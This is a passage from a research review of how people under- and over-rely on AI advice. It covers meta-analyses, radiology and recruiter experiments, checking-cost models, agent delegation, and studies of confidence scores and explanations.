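| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

In more than 95% of the systems studied, the person made the final decision. Where the AI was better, people could have matched it by accepting every answer, so the loss of 0.54 is mostly the net effect of not following its advice.

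Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with two tasks from one study. The AI was right 73% of the time on both. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always following it. People classifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to follow advice about it. If so, people who are bad at a task need the AI most but are also worst at judging when to rely on it.

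Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, they used AI agents to find and read the studies, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 below the better of people alone and AI alone, or 0.20 below without outlying experiments. The margin of error overlaps with that of the 2024 estimate, so the shortfall has not clearly grown, but there is no sign that stronger models have removed it.

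The 2024 analysis found a gain for people who were better than their AI, but the 2026 analysis did not clearly reproduce it. In the newer data, AI helped people by a wide margin when it was better than they were, but not when they were better. Neither analysis measured trust, and the 2026 one covers only peer-reviewed experiments, so it probably includes few of the newest models.

### What a cautious person may be protecting

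Some of what looks like undertrust when people are scored on accuracy may be good judgement about which errors are worse. Agarwal and colleagues estimated from the radiologists' treatment decisions that they typically considered a false alarm half as bad as a missed finding. A radiologist with those priorities should recommend follow-up whenever the chance of disease is above one in three, even though a threshold of one in two would maximise accuracy.

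Suppose a radiologist overrides the AI's all-clear on five scans, and two of the patients turn out to have the disease. Accuracy falls, because the radiologist made three mistakes and the AI would have made two. But catching the two cases of disease matters more than avoiding three false alarms. Accuracy alone doesn't capture that benefit, and Vaccaro and colleagues limit their conclusion to the aspects of performance that researchers chose to measure.

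People can also outperform the AI on particular kinds of cases. Agarwal and colleagues found that CheXpert was more accurate overall than most radiologists, but that radiologists working alone did better where its predictions were uncertain. If missed findings are harmful enough, the best policy in their data sends about half of the cases to a person, who in most of those cases shouldn't see the AI's prediction. Heavily discounting the AI's predictions may also have protected some radiologists from their own double-counting, but in Kong and colleagues' model that would apply only to the minority who were more accurate than the AI.

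The quiz tournament gives a more direct example of caution that helped. When players raced to answer first, an AI agent could answer for its team without asking. A wrong answer could lose the team five points and shut it out of the question. One agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the correct answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute it. *AI, Take the Wheel* estimates that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their agents when they did than they would have by leaving them on, though nobody can know whether a human would have answered in the agent's place. The ninth team, one of the strongest, muted its agents too aggressively and lost points the agents would have won.

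Low trust does not always provide this protection. In Clare's experiment with unmanned vehicles, operators who had read negative comments about the scheduler made more wrongful attacks than the others. The teams that muted their agents had a more specific reason for caution. They had watched those agents answer, and they muted them more on topics where AI did badly, such as music and spatial reasoning.

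## What is lost when people trust the AI too much

Overtrust lowers performance because people accept wrong advice they could have caught, put less effort into the task, and become less aware of what they don't know.

In the earlier example, a person is right on 70 of 100 questions and an AI is right on 90. If the person adopts all the AI's answers, they get about seven questions wrong that they would have got right alone. They trust the AI too much only if they could have recognised some of those seven errors without also rejecting too many of its right answers.

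### Accepting wrong advice

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The suggested ratings were right for the first ten mammograms, which made the system look credible, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

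| Radiologist's experience | Right category after a right suggestion | Right category after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| A lot | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If these rates hold for the last 40 images, the least experienced radiologists got about 62% of them right and the most experienced about 71%. Accepting every suggestion would have given 70%. The least experienced lost accuracy both by accepting many wrong suggestions and by rejecting some right ones. After ten right suggestions in a row, they also had little reason to expect that nearly a third of the rest would be wrong.

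Other experiments show the same two-sided effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals. Correct advice made an accurate decision about ten times as likely (presumably in odds), while wrong advice made participants less accurate than they were without AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2023 experiment in which consultants using AI completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster on work that the AI did well. On a task just beyond the AI's abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to answer correctly than consultants without it. Today's models could probably do many tasks that the 2023 AI could not, but users still have to know where the limit is.

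*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, by Shaw and Nave, connects such losses to trust as an attitude. Shaw and Nave secretly varied whether an AI's answers were right, and found that participants who trusted AI more were more prone to "cognitive surrender", their term for adopting its answers with little thought. Participants who had lower reasoning ability or enjoyed thinking less were also more prone to it, so it's hard to say how much of the difference trust itself caused.

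Undertrust is sometimes more common than overtrust. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public. The rate of following wrong advice was 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other, and people in both samples discounted right advice significantly more often.

### Why people check a better AI less

Checking takes effort, and the more reliable the AI is, the less a person gains from it. The expected gain from checking one answer is

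gain = (1 − r) × d × L − c

where r is the AI's reliability, d is the chance that a check catches an error, L is what catching an error is worth to the person, and c is what the check costs them. Suppose a check costs $1 worth of effort and catches 80% of errors, and each error caught is worth $10. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, checking gains the person $1 per answer. With one that is right 95% of the time, it loses them 60 cents.

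The person in this example should stop checking once the AI is right more than 87.5% of the time. The team is then 95% accurate with the 75% AI, because the person checks its answers, but only 90% accurate with a 90% AI, because the person doesn't. The person isn't overtrusting the 90% AI, since the effort they save is worth more to them than catching its errors, but their employer loses out if errors harm the employer more than the person. Overtrust makes things worse, because someone who mistakes the 75% AI for a 95% one stops checking when checking is still worthwhile.

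Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, consider an employer who can give the final say either to an AI, whose choices fit the employer's aims better, or to a person, who then has more reason to find out which option is best. An employer who wants the person to make that effort is more likely to let the person decide, to invest less in the AI's reliability, and to adopt an AI that may be biased.

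Paying people to stay alert also gets more expensive as errors become rarer. If a check takes 10 cents' worth of effort and never misses an error, the reward for each error caught must be at least $1 when the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, and at least $10 when it is wrong in 1%. Bastani and Cachon call this the human–AI contracting paradox, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When better AI makes oversight harder*. Even small amounts of effort affect what people do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that workers in the greenhouse gas experiment by Beck and colleagues were less likely to correct the AI's errors when a correction took extra effort.

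*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper by Dell'Acqua, turns the argument into a model of hiring. An AI scores each candidate. The recruiter can go by the score or find out for certain, at a cost C, whether the candidate is good enough. The recruiter checks only when going by the score would leave a chance of error greater than C. The table shows one case, in which half of the candidates are good enough and C is a fifth of the value of a right decision.

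| Accuracy of the AI alone | Candidates the recruiter checks | Accuracy of the team |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 75% | 60% | 96.0% |
| 80% | 45% | 95.6% |
| 85% | 32% | 95.9% |
| 97% | 6% | 98.8% |

The team does worst with an AI of middling quality, but only slightly, and the 75% and 85% AIs give almost the same result. In the model, which of these two makes the better team depends on C, the penalty on effort. The 75% AI is better when C is 0.1, by 99.0% to 98.4%, and the 85% AI is better when C is 0.3, by 92.9% to 91.0%.

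In this model, misjudging the AI does far more damage than a change in its quality does. A recruiter who mistakes the 75% AI for the 85% one checks only 38% of candidates, and the team's accuracy drops from 96% to about 90%. Underrating the AI never lowers accuracy. This asymmetry depends on the model's assumption that a recruiter who makes an effort is always right, but in Dell'Acqua's own experiment recruiters without AI were right only 72% of the time.

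Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, find a similar asymmetry in a different way. They model a worker with limited capacity who chooses how much effort to put into each project. If the worker judges the AI accurately, a better AI raises total output, because effort saved on one project goes into others. If the worker overrates the AI, they can withdraw so much effort that, over some range, a better AI lowers total output. If the worker underrates the AI, output still rises as the AI improves, but more slowly.

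### Recruiters with a better and a worse AI

For the experiment, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters at their usual hourly rates, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each reviewed 44 job applications and decided which candidates were good enough at mathematics to interview. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included a mathematics test, so there was a right answer for every candidate.

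The recruiters were randomly assigned to work with no AI or with one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or almost always. Those with an AI read how accurate it was before they started. The recruiters first judged four applications alone and eight with the AI, and learned after each one whether they were right. They then judged 32 more without feedback, and only these counted towards the results. The figures below combine the averages for recruiters without AI with Dell'Acqua's estimates of each AI's effect.

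| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI | n/a | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Right decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Score weighted by confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |

The effect on time is the clearest result. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent much longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, who spent about as long as those with no AI. This means the worse AI made people work more, rather than the better AI making them work less. Recruiters with the worse AI don't seem to have used the extra time to open more of each application, because the number of clicks did not differ significantly.

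The evidence on accuracy is weaker. The one-point difference in right decisions between recruiters using the two AIs could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Recruiters with the 75% AI had a clearer advantage on the score weighted by confidence, which rewards people for being sure when they are right and unsure when they are wrong, but even there the p-value was 0.05 or 0.06. The recruiters with the worse AI may have been better at knowing how sure to be, rather than at picking candidates.

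Popular accounts make the result sound stronger than it is. The HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls it "clear and striking". Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a passage from Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* which says that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than recruiters with no AI. In Dell'Acqua's tables, the recruiters with high-quality AI did slightly better than those without AI.

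Collins also points out that the 85% AI would have done about ten percentage points better without the recruiters. The rates in the table explain the gap: in every 100 applications, recruiters with this AI accepted about 7 wrong recommendations and rejected about 18 right ones. Although the experiment is famous for showing overtrust, its recruiters therefore seem to have trusted the AI too little more often than too much. Even those who knew that their AI was right more than 99% of the time overrode it on 15% of applications.

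For the 75% AI, the same calculation implies that recruiters rejected about 95% of its wrong recommendations but only 31% of its right ones. That would be remarkable for people who were right 72% of the time on their own, so the 53% rate of following the AI may be somewhat misleading.

It is also uncertain whether the difference in accuracy between the two AIs caused the difference in behaviour. The instructions said that the better AI "made a few mistakes" and the worse one "made some mistakes", and Collins suspects that people reacted more to the wording than to the percentages. Collins would like to see a replication, and expects the effect on time to be more likely to replicate than the effect on accuracy.

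### Losing the sense of not knowing

People who realise they don't know something can leave the question open or ask someone else. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how AI affects this ability in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, and could always decline to answer. Some could get an answer from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model whose name they did not see.

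In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people with access to it declined 6%. The AI sometimes failed to respond, so the second experiment used answers it had given earlier. There, people without AI declined 44% and people with it declined 3%. The other three experiments added payment for accuracy. Half the participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

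| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI answered more questions and got fewer right, so some must have given up answers that they knew or could have guessed. In the third experiment, they also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Without AI or payment, their average rating was 29.6, close to the 28% they got right. With AI it was 75.9, although they got only 10% right.

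Payment reduced the harm somewhat but left most of it in place. In the fourth experiment, which reminded people of the payment rule before every question, they consulted the AI on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. In the fifth, the AI's answer appeared automatically, so the gain in accuracy must have come from people overriding it more often. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of payment on declining to answer, but none of the three experiments supported this. Under the payment rule, answering makes sense only when a person is more likely to be right than wrong, and in the fourth experiment people lost an average of about half a cent per question without AI and six cents with it.

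Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that the AI would get wrong, so their experiments measure the harm done when the AI errs, not the net effect of having AI. They also tried the questions on three stronger models, which all failed on the hardest ones but often got the others right. If a model is usually right, it would mostly make sense for people to answer rather than decline. Nobody has yet tested whether people would stop declining to the same extent with such a model.

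Marcoccia and colleagues go too far when they argue that, because the advice was usually wrong, participants can't have been delegating sensibly. The participants got no feedback and had no way of knowing that this AI was bad at these questions. Some may have expected it to be right three times in four, and a confidence of 76 would be about right for an AI that good. The experiments also didn't measure trust. People may have trusted the AI, or a fluent answer may have stopped them from doubting further, or having any answer at all may have made it feel easier to commit to one.

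### Handing work to an agent

All three losses can occur together when an AI agent does a whole task. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a large technology company spend 30 minutes on a data-science task with an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The task, which the company had used to assess job applicants, was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave.

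Participants were told in the instructions that the dataset had no record of who had left. They therefore had to make up a stand-in, for example by counting people as likely leavers if they worked very long hours. By default, the agent built the stand-in from the same columns that it then used to make predictions. This is like defining likely leavers by their hours and then using hours to predict who they are. The resulting model has a measured accuracy of 90% or more, but that figure doesn't show whether it can predict who leaves.

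Of the 15 participants who trained a model, 11 had this flaw in their work. None of them noticed it, including four who were experts by the study's measure. One participant had agents criticise each other's work, and another asked the agent to check its output against the requirements. Both finished every part of the task, but neither found the flaw.

Participants who delegated more to the agent completed more of the work but understood less of it. The nine who began by pasting the task description into the agent completed 82% of the required work on average, while the five who explored the data and broke the task down completed 18%. The more involved participants stayed, the better they could explain afterwards what they had built (a correlation of 0.73), and two designers who handed in complete work could not explain any of it.

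Ma and colleagues also report that people who delegated more were more likely to produce invalid solutions, but the evidence for this is weaker. The group that pasted in the task averaged 51% for validity, compared with 65% for the group that explored the data. When Ma and colleagues compared participants with high and low understanding, the difference in validity was not statistically significant. Someone who never trained a model couldn't make the most common mistake, so people who delegated more may have produced more invalid solutions partly because they got further. The original assessment allowed several days, and with more time the careful participants might have finished too.

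Participants who had reported more trust in AI beforehand were much more confident in what they produced (a correlation of 0.68), but their trust had no clear relation to how complete or valid the work was. Their stated willingness to delegate was also a poor guide to what they did. Seven of the 12 novices were less involved than they had said they would be, perhaps because they had been describing their usual work and this task was unfamiliar. One designer said, "as I don't know ... I will let AI do it."

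### When too much trust costs little

The results of pairing people with AI vary widely. In the updated analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, about 94% of the variation in how teams compared with the better of the person or the AI working alone came from real differences between experiments rather than chance. The harm from overtrust probably varies just as much, because it depends on how many errors the AI makes, how serious each one is, and how many the person would have caught by being more careful.

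Trusting an AI too much can be expensive even when its errors are rare, if each error is expensive enough. An AI that is wrong once in 1,000 cases still costs an average of $50 per case if each error costs $50,000. When errors do little harm and are easy to reverse, as with a suggested word in an email, a person can accept nearly everything and fix what turns out to be wrong. Checking every suggestion might take more time than fixing the errors.

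Overtrust can also do little harm when the person couldn't have caught the AI's errors anyway. Suppose an AI answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a careful person spots 40% of its errors but also wrongly rejects 5% of its right answers. The person fixes four errors and introduces 4.5 new ones, so they would do slightly better by accepting every answer.

Inexperienced people often have trouble spotting an AI's mistakes. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that AI suggestions significantly improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. Biased suggestions removed much of that improvement, so these physicians probably struggled to tell when the AI was wrong.

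But a person who can't spot an error may still be able to avoid acting on it. Most of the people in the film experiments couldn't have known that the AI had the turtle's colour wrong, but they could have declined to answer, as participants without AI often did. A manager who can't find the flaw in a prediction model can ask a specialist to check it before anyone relies on it. Overtrust therefore does the least harm when people have no such alternative and must act on either the AI's answer or a worse one of their own.

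## Showing people how reliable the AI is

People could avoid losses from both undertrust and overtrust if they knew how likely the AI was to be right in each case. They could then follow it only when it was more likely to be right than they were. This selective reliance makes accuracy peak at a middle level of reliance. An overall accuracy figure, such as "right 75% of the time", isn't enough because it is the same for every case. Researchers have therefore tested displays that attach a confidence score or an explanation to each answer.

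### What the person needs to know

Confidence scores have to be well calibrated, meaning that the AI is right on 80% of the answers it scores at 80%, on 60% of those it scores at 60%, and so on. (Calibration here describes the AI's scores, not the person's trust.) The scores also have to vary. An AI that is right 75% of the time and reports 75% on every answer is perfectly calibrated, but people can't use its scores to tell which answers to doubt.

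The person then has to compare the score with their own chance of being right. A score of 70% is a good reason to follow the AI when they could only guess at the answer, but a poor one when they nearly always get that kind of question right.

Suppose an AI is right on 90% of the easier half of cases and 60% of the harder half, while a person is right on 70% of each half. The person follows the AI whenever its score is higher than their estimate of their own chance of being right.

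| Situation | Where the person follows the AI | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Everything works | Easier half | 80% |
| The AI reports 75% on every case | Everywhere | 75% |
| The AI's scores for the two halves are swapped | Harder half | 65% |
| The person thinks they are right 95% of the time | Nowhere | 70% |
| The person is really right on 80% of the easier half and 60% of the harder half, and knows it | Easier half | 75% |

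With swapped scores, the team does worse than either the person or the AI alone. In the last row, the display is accurate and the person reads it correctly, but always following the AI would work just as well, because the person has no better answer when the AI's confidence is low.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes a 2026 summary of earlier work in which this last problem occurred.

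In that work, confidence scores made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations when its confidence was high than when it was low. Their decisions were no better, though, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI and so had no better alternative when they didn't follow it.

### When the confidence score is wrong

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), 184 people solved 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from what they believed was an AI. The advice was labelled as high, medium or low confidence. The researchers had scripted the advice to be right on 10 of the puzzles. They report that accuracy rose by 20% when the confidence labels were well calibrated and by 2% when they were miscalibrated.

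These figures are in percentage points, and they compare people's final answers with their own first answers. People working alone in a pilot study got about 26% of the puzzles right. A rise of 20 points would take them to 46%, whereas a relative rise of 20% would take them only to 31%. Everyone saw confidence labels, so the figures don't compare people who saw them with people who didn't.

All participants also used the same AI. Fregosi and colleagues classed its confidence as calibrated or miscalibrated on each puzzle separately. On eight puzzles, the confidence label fitted the advice, which was either right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. On seven, the advice was either wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence, and on the other five the label was medium. So only 8 of the 15 high or low labels fitted the advice, and nobody worked with an AI that was well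 calibrated overall. The calibrated and miscalibrated groups also contained different puzzles, which may account for some of the difference.

The experiment is better evidence of how strongly a label can sway people. The rates below are rough because I calculated them from the study's odds ratios.

| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Took right advice after a wrong first answer | about 3 in 5 | about 1 in 6 |
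| Gave up a right first answer after wrong advice | about 1 in 3 | about 1 in 8 |

People were more willing to follow advice labelled high-confidence, whether it was right or wrong. The labels so changed how much people relied on the AI from puzzle to puzzle, which helped them tell right advice from wrong when the labels were accurate and made them worse at it when the labels were inaccurate. The study didn't measure trust as an attitude, though participants rated confident advice as more useful.

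In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave each person an AI with one consistent kind of bias. In their first experiment, 126 people judged whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence score was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. People working alone got about 65% right.

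| Average confidence shown | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of adopting the AI's advice | 40% | 57% | 70% |
| Gain in accuracy over first answers | 6.5 points | 11.9 points | 7.2 points |

Only 29% of people with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one correctly identified its bias, fewer than would be expected from guessing among the three possible answers. Their trust ratings did not differ significantly between groups.

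This experiment is rare in that it pushed reliance both up and down and found the best performance in the middle. But the middle display was also the truthful one, so the result fits the claim that performance peaks when trust matches the AI's reliability at least as well as the claim that it peaks at a fixed intermediate level. People's ability to tell good advice from bad also seems to have changed along with their reliance. On Li and colleagues' measures, AI overconfidence increased misuse without reducing disuse, and underconfidence increased disuse without reducing misuse.

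In a second experiment, another 126 people learned whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and got feedback during practice. About three quarters of those with a biased AI now recognised the bias, but this helped them little. With the overconfident AI, misuse fell from 41% to 32%, but disuse rose from 73% to 80%, and the gain in accuracy was 8.0 points, about the same as before.

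The warning also lowered trust in the underconfident AI's predictions, although it told people that the AI was better than its confidence scores suggested. People seem to have treated a fault in the scores as a fault in the answers. The warning lowered average trust without clearly improving discrimination.

### The person's own chance of being right

How much people rely on an AI can depend more on their own confidence than on the AI's. In *Why not both?*, Papantonis and Belle (2023) asked 112 people to predict whether someone earned more than $100,000 a year, with help from a model that was right 75% of the time. Participants rated their reliance on the model 7.8% lower when they were confident themselves, but only 2.4% higher when the model was confident. Accuracy improved most consistently when the person was unsure and the model was sure.

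*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 206 cases where 27 people disagreed with an AI. They adopted the AI's answer 82% of the time when they were least confident in their own, and 36% when they were most confident. This is sensible only if people know when they are likely to be right.

Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, tried to supply the missing half of the comparison by estimating each person's "correctness likelihood", their chance of being right on a particular case. The task was to predict from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The method had four steps:

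1. The person judged 20 profiles without help.
2. The system fitted a set of simple decision rules to those answers.
3. The person corrected any rules that didn't match how they had decided.
4. For each new profile, the system applied the rules to similar profiles with known answers and calculated how often the person would have been right, giving closer matches more weight.

In a preliminary test with 30 people, the corrected rules predicted about 81% of their later decisions. The estimates of each person's accuracy were less precise and had a correlation of 0.48 with their actual accuracy.

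The main experiment compared three ways of using these estimates. The first showed the person's and the AI's chances of being right side by side. The second asked for the person's answer before showing the AI's whenever the person had the better chance. The third always showed an explanation but hid the AI's recommendation when the person had the better chance.

| What people got | Accuracy |
|---|---|
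| No AI | 72.1% |
| The AI's advice and its confidence | 72.0% |
| Both chances side by side | 75.8% |
| An order that depended on who had the better chance | 76.7% |
| No recommendation where the person had the better chance | 75.4% |

The AI alone was right 70% of the time, so all three methods produced complementarity. They did so mainly by making people less likely to agree with the AI when it was wrong. When the AI was right, people's rate of agreement did not differ significantly from the rate among people who saw only the AI's confidence. Ma and colleagues suggest that there was little room for improvement, because people without AI already gave the right answer in 80% of those cases.

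This improvement in discrimination came without a significant change in people's ratings of trust in the AI. But the evidence for the display itself is weaker than it looks in the table. Only the change of order was significantly better than showing the AI's confidence (p = 0.027). The p-value for the side-by-side display was 0.078. About a quarter of the people who saw both chances said they ignored them, and nearly as many doubted that the system could estimate their ability.

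Hiding the recommendation also had a drawback. When the AI had low confidence but was right, people in that group did worse than those who always saw its advice. Some may have got used to working without the advice.

### What explanations add

An explanation should help people judge whether the AI's reasoning is sound, but it can also just persuade them. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested this on beer reviews, book reviews and the law-school admission questions that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed. Each condition had about 100 people. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in a review or a short argument for an answer.

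Showing people the AI's confidence alone was enough to make them more accurate with the AI than either was alone on all three tasks. On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, the AI 84%, and people with the AI 89%. The AI was right on 24 of the 25 reviews where it was more confident and 18 of the 25 where it was less confident. Someone who followed the AI on the 25 more confident reviews and was right on 82% of the rest would also have scored 89%.

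Explanations didn't improve on this. On the beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. They had become more willing to accept its advice in general, without getting better at telling when it was right. On the book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes on their own, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing them may have taught people to rely on the AI less.

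They also tried showing people arguments for the two most likely answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less in those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy didn't significantly improve. Doubting the AI helps only if the person can find the right answer. People also had to catch the rare mistakes the AI made with high confidence.

Explanations may still be useful for helping people understand the model. In Papantonis and Belle's experiment, people who saw explanations understood it better, even though confidence scores were enough to produce the gain in accuracy. But Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* reports that neither explanations nor confidence scores had a significant average effect on joint performance across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled in 2024. Because this is an average, the displays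 could have helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

### When reliance rises more than accuracy

People's reliance on a better AI can rise much more than their accuracy, because following it on a few more randomly chosen cases improves accuracy only slightly.

*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) found such a gap in two experiments with 1,511 people in total. Participants predicted the chance that couples who met at speed-dating events would want a second date. They then saw a prediction from a model that was right about 79% of the time, and could revise their own. Some also saw which factors influenced the model's predictions, either in general or for that couple, and some learned the couple's actual decision.

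The explanations didn't reliably increase reliance or accuracy. Learning the outcomes increased the advice weight by about 0.30 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.27 in the second. Error fell by only 0.16 and 0.05, and the second reduction could easily be due to chance. Ahn and colleagues call the advice weight "behavioral trust", but it measures reliance, so the experiments don't show whether people's attitude to the AI changed.

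The gap arose partly because some of the extra movement was erratic. With feedback, people went beyond the AI's prediction in 21% of cases, compared with 8% without it, and moved away from the prediction in 7%, compared with 3%. People relied on the AI more on average, but their ability to use its advice well did not improve as much.

Ahn and colleagues also found that the benefit of the advice rose and then fell as the advice weight increased. But their fitted curve peaks at a weight of about 2, which means moving twice the distance from one's first answer to the AI's prediction. To reach that peak, someone who first said 40% and then saw the AI say 60% would have to answer 80%.

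Such a high peak may be partly due to how they measured error, as the distance between the prediction and an outcome of 0 or 1. If a couple has a 70% chance of wanting a second date, a correct prediction of 70% has an expected error of 0.42, while a prediction of 100% has an expected error of 0.30. Between ignoring the AI and fully adopting its prediction, greater reliance was associated with better results, so this curve does not support a moderate advice weight.

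### Language models that express doubt

Some claims in a chatbot's answer can be much more doubtful than others. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested three ways of showing uncertainty to 192 people answering hard medical questions. GPT-4o mini, a small and now dated OpenAI model, wrote the eight answers, four of which were wrong. Participants saw either no uncertainty information, one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on each word.

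| Display | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

Shading the words raised agreement by about six points whether the AI was right or wrong, so people relied on the AI more without getting better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. None of the displays significantly changed accuracy or people's confidence in the AI's answers. This may be partly because language models are often overconfident when they are wrong. The shading was also based on how predictable each word was to the model, which is different from the chance that a claim is true.

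Another drawback of scoring each step was that people checked the answers less often. They clicked a link to check the answer on 32% of questions, down from 56%, and ran searches on 25%, down from 34%. People may have felt that the scores made their own checking unnecessary.

Changing the model's wording has produced more encouraging results. Steyvers, Smyth and colleagues (2024) report in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that people overestimated the accuracy of answers with standard explanations, and that longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the wording reflected the model's confidence in each answer, people's confidence came closer to the model's (better calibration) and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones (better discrimination). These improvements were in people's judgements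 of the AI, not in decisions they made with it.

The benefit seems to depend on expressing doubt selectively. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* also describes a study in which hedging made people less confident and less willing to accept answers, but no more accurate. When a model hedges every answer, people have a reason to trust it less, but they can't use the hedging to decide which answers to reject.

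Seeing a language model's reasoning can make people accept too many of its answers. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tested people who could not check the answers themselves. Reasoning traces and explanations written after the answer made them more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites evidence that people often judge a model's reasoning by how plausible it sounds. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but that citations can also raise trust when they support the answer only weakly.

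In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people reported about the same reliance on the AI whether it explained its verdict, explained its uncertainty or gave no explanation. They were slightly more confident in their decisions when the AI expressed high certainty.

In the false-trust study, only a "dual explanation", which presumably presents a case for and against the answer, improved discrimination. Bansal and colleagues found that two-sided explanations made people more suspicious of doubtful advice but not significantly more accurate. The results may differ because people had different tasks, and it is easier to recognise that an answer is probably wrong than to work out the right one.

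## Procedures and practice that change how people use the AI's answer

Confidence scores and explanations help only people who make the effort to use them. Other interventions keep the AI's answer the same but change how people use it, for example by having them answer first, wait for the advice, read a warning, or practise with feedback. Many of these procedures lead people to accept fewer of the AI's errors. People may have become better at spotting errors, or they may only be following the AI less in general, which may not improve their results.

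### Moving along the curve or raising it

Following the AI less and spotting its errors better have different effects on accuracy, as the earlier example of selective reliance shows. In that example, the AI was right in 75% of cases and the person in 70%.

| Share of cases followed | Accuracy, recognising the AI's better cases half the time | Accuracy, recognising them every time |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 74.1% | 76.8% |
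| 70% | 76.1% | 78.8% |
| 90% | 75.6% | 76.8% |

Suppose a person in the middle column follows the AI on 90% of cases. A procedure that cuts this to 70% brings them to the peak of their curve and raises their accuracy by half a percentage point. Cutting it to 30% takes them past the peak and leaves their accuracy 1.5 points lower than at 90%. A procedure that teaches them to recognise the cases where the AI does better moves them to the right-hand column, where accuracy is higher at each of these levels of reliance.

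Any procedure's effect on accuracy has two parts:

change in accuracy = (1 − r) × gain − r × loss

Here r is the AI's reliability, the gain is how much more often people are right when the AI is wrong, and the loss is how much less often they are right when the AI is right. It takes at least three points of gain to offset each point of loss when the AI is right 75% of the time, and at least nine when it is right 90% of the time.

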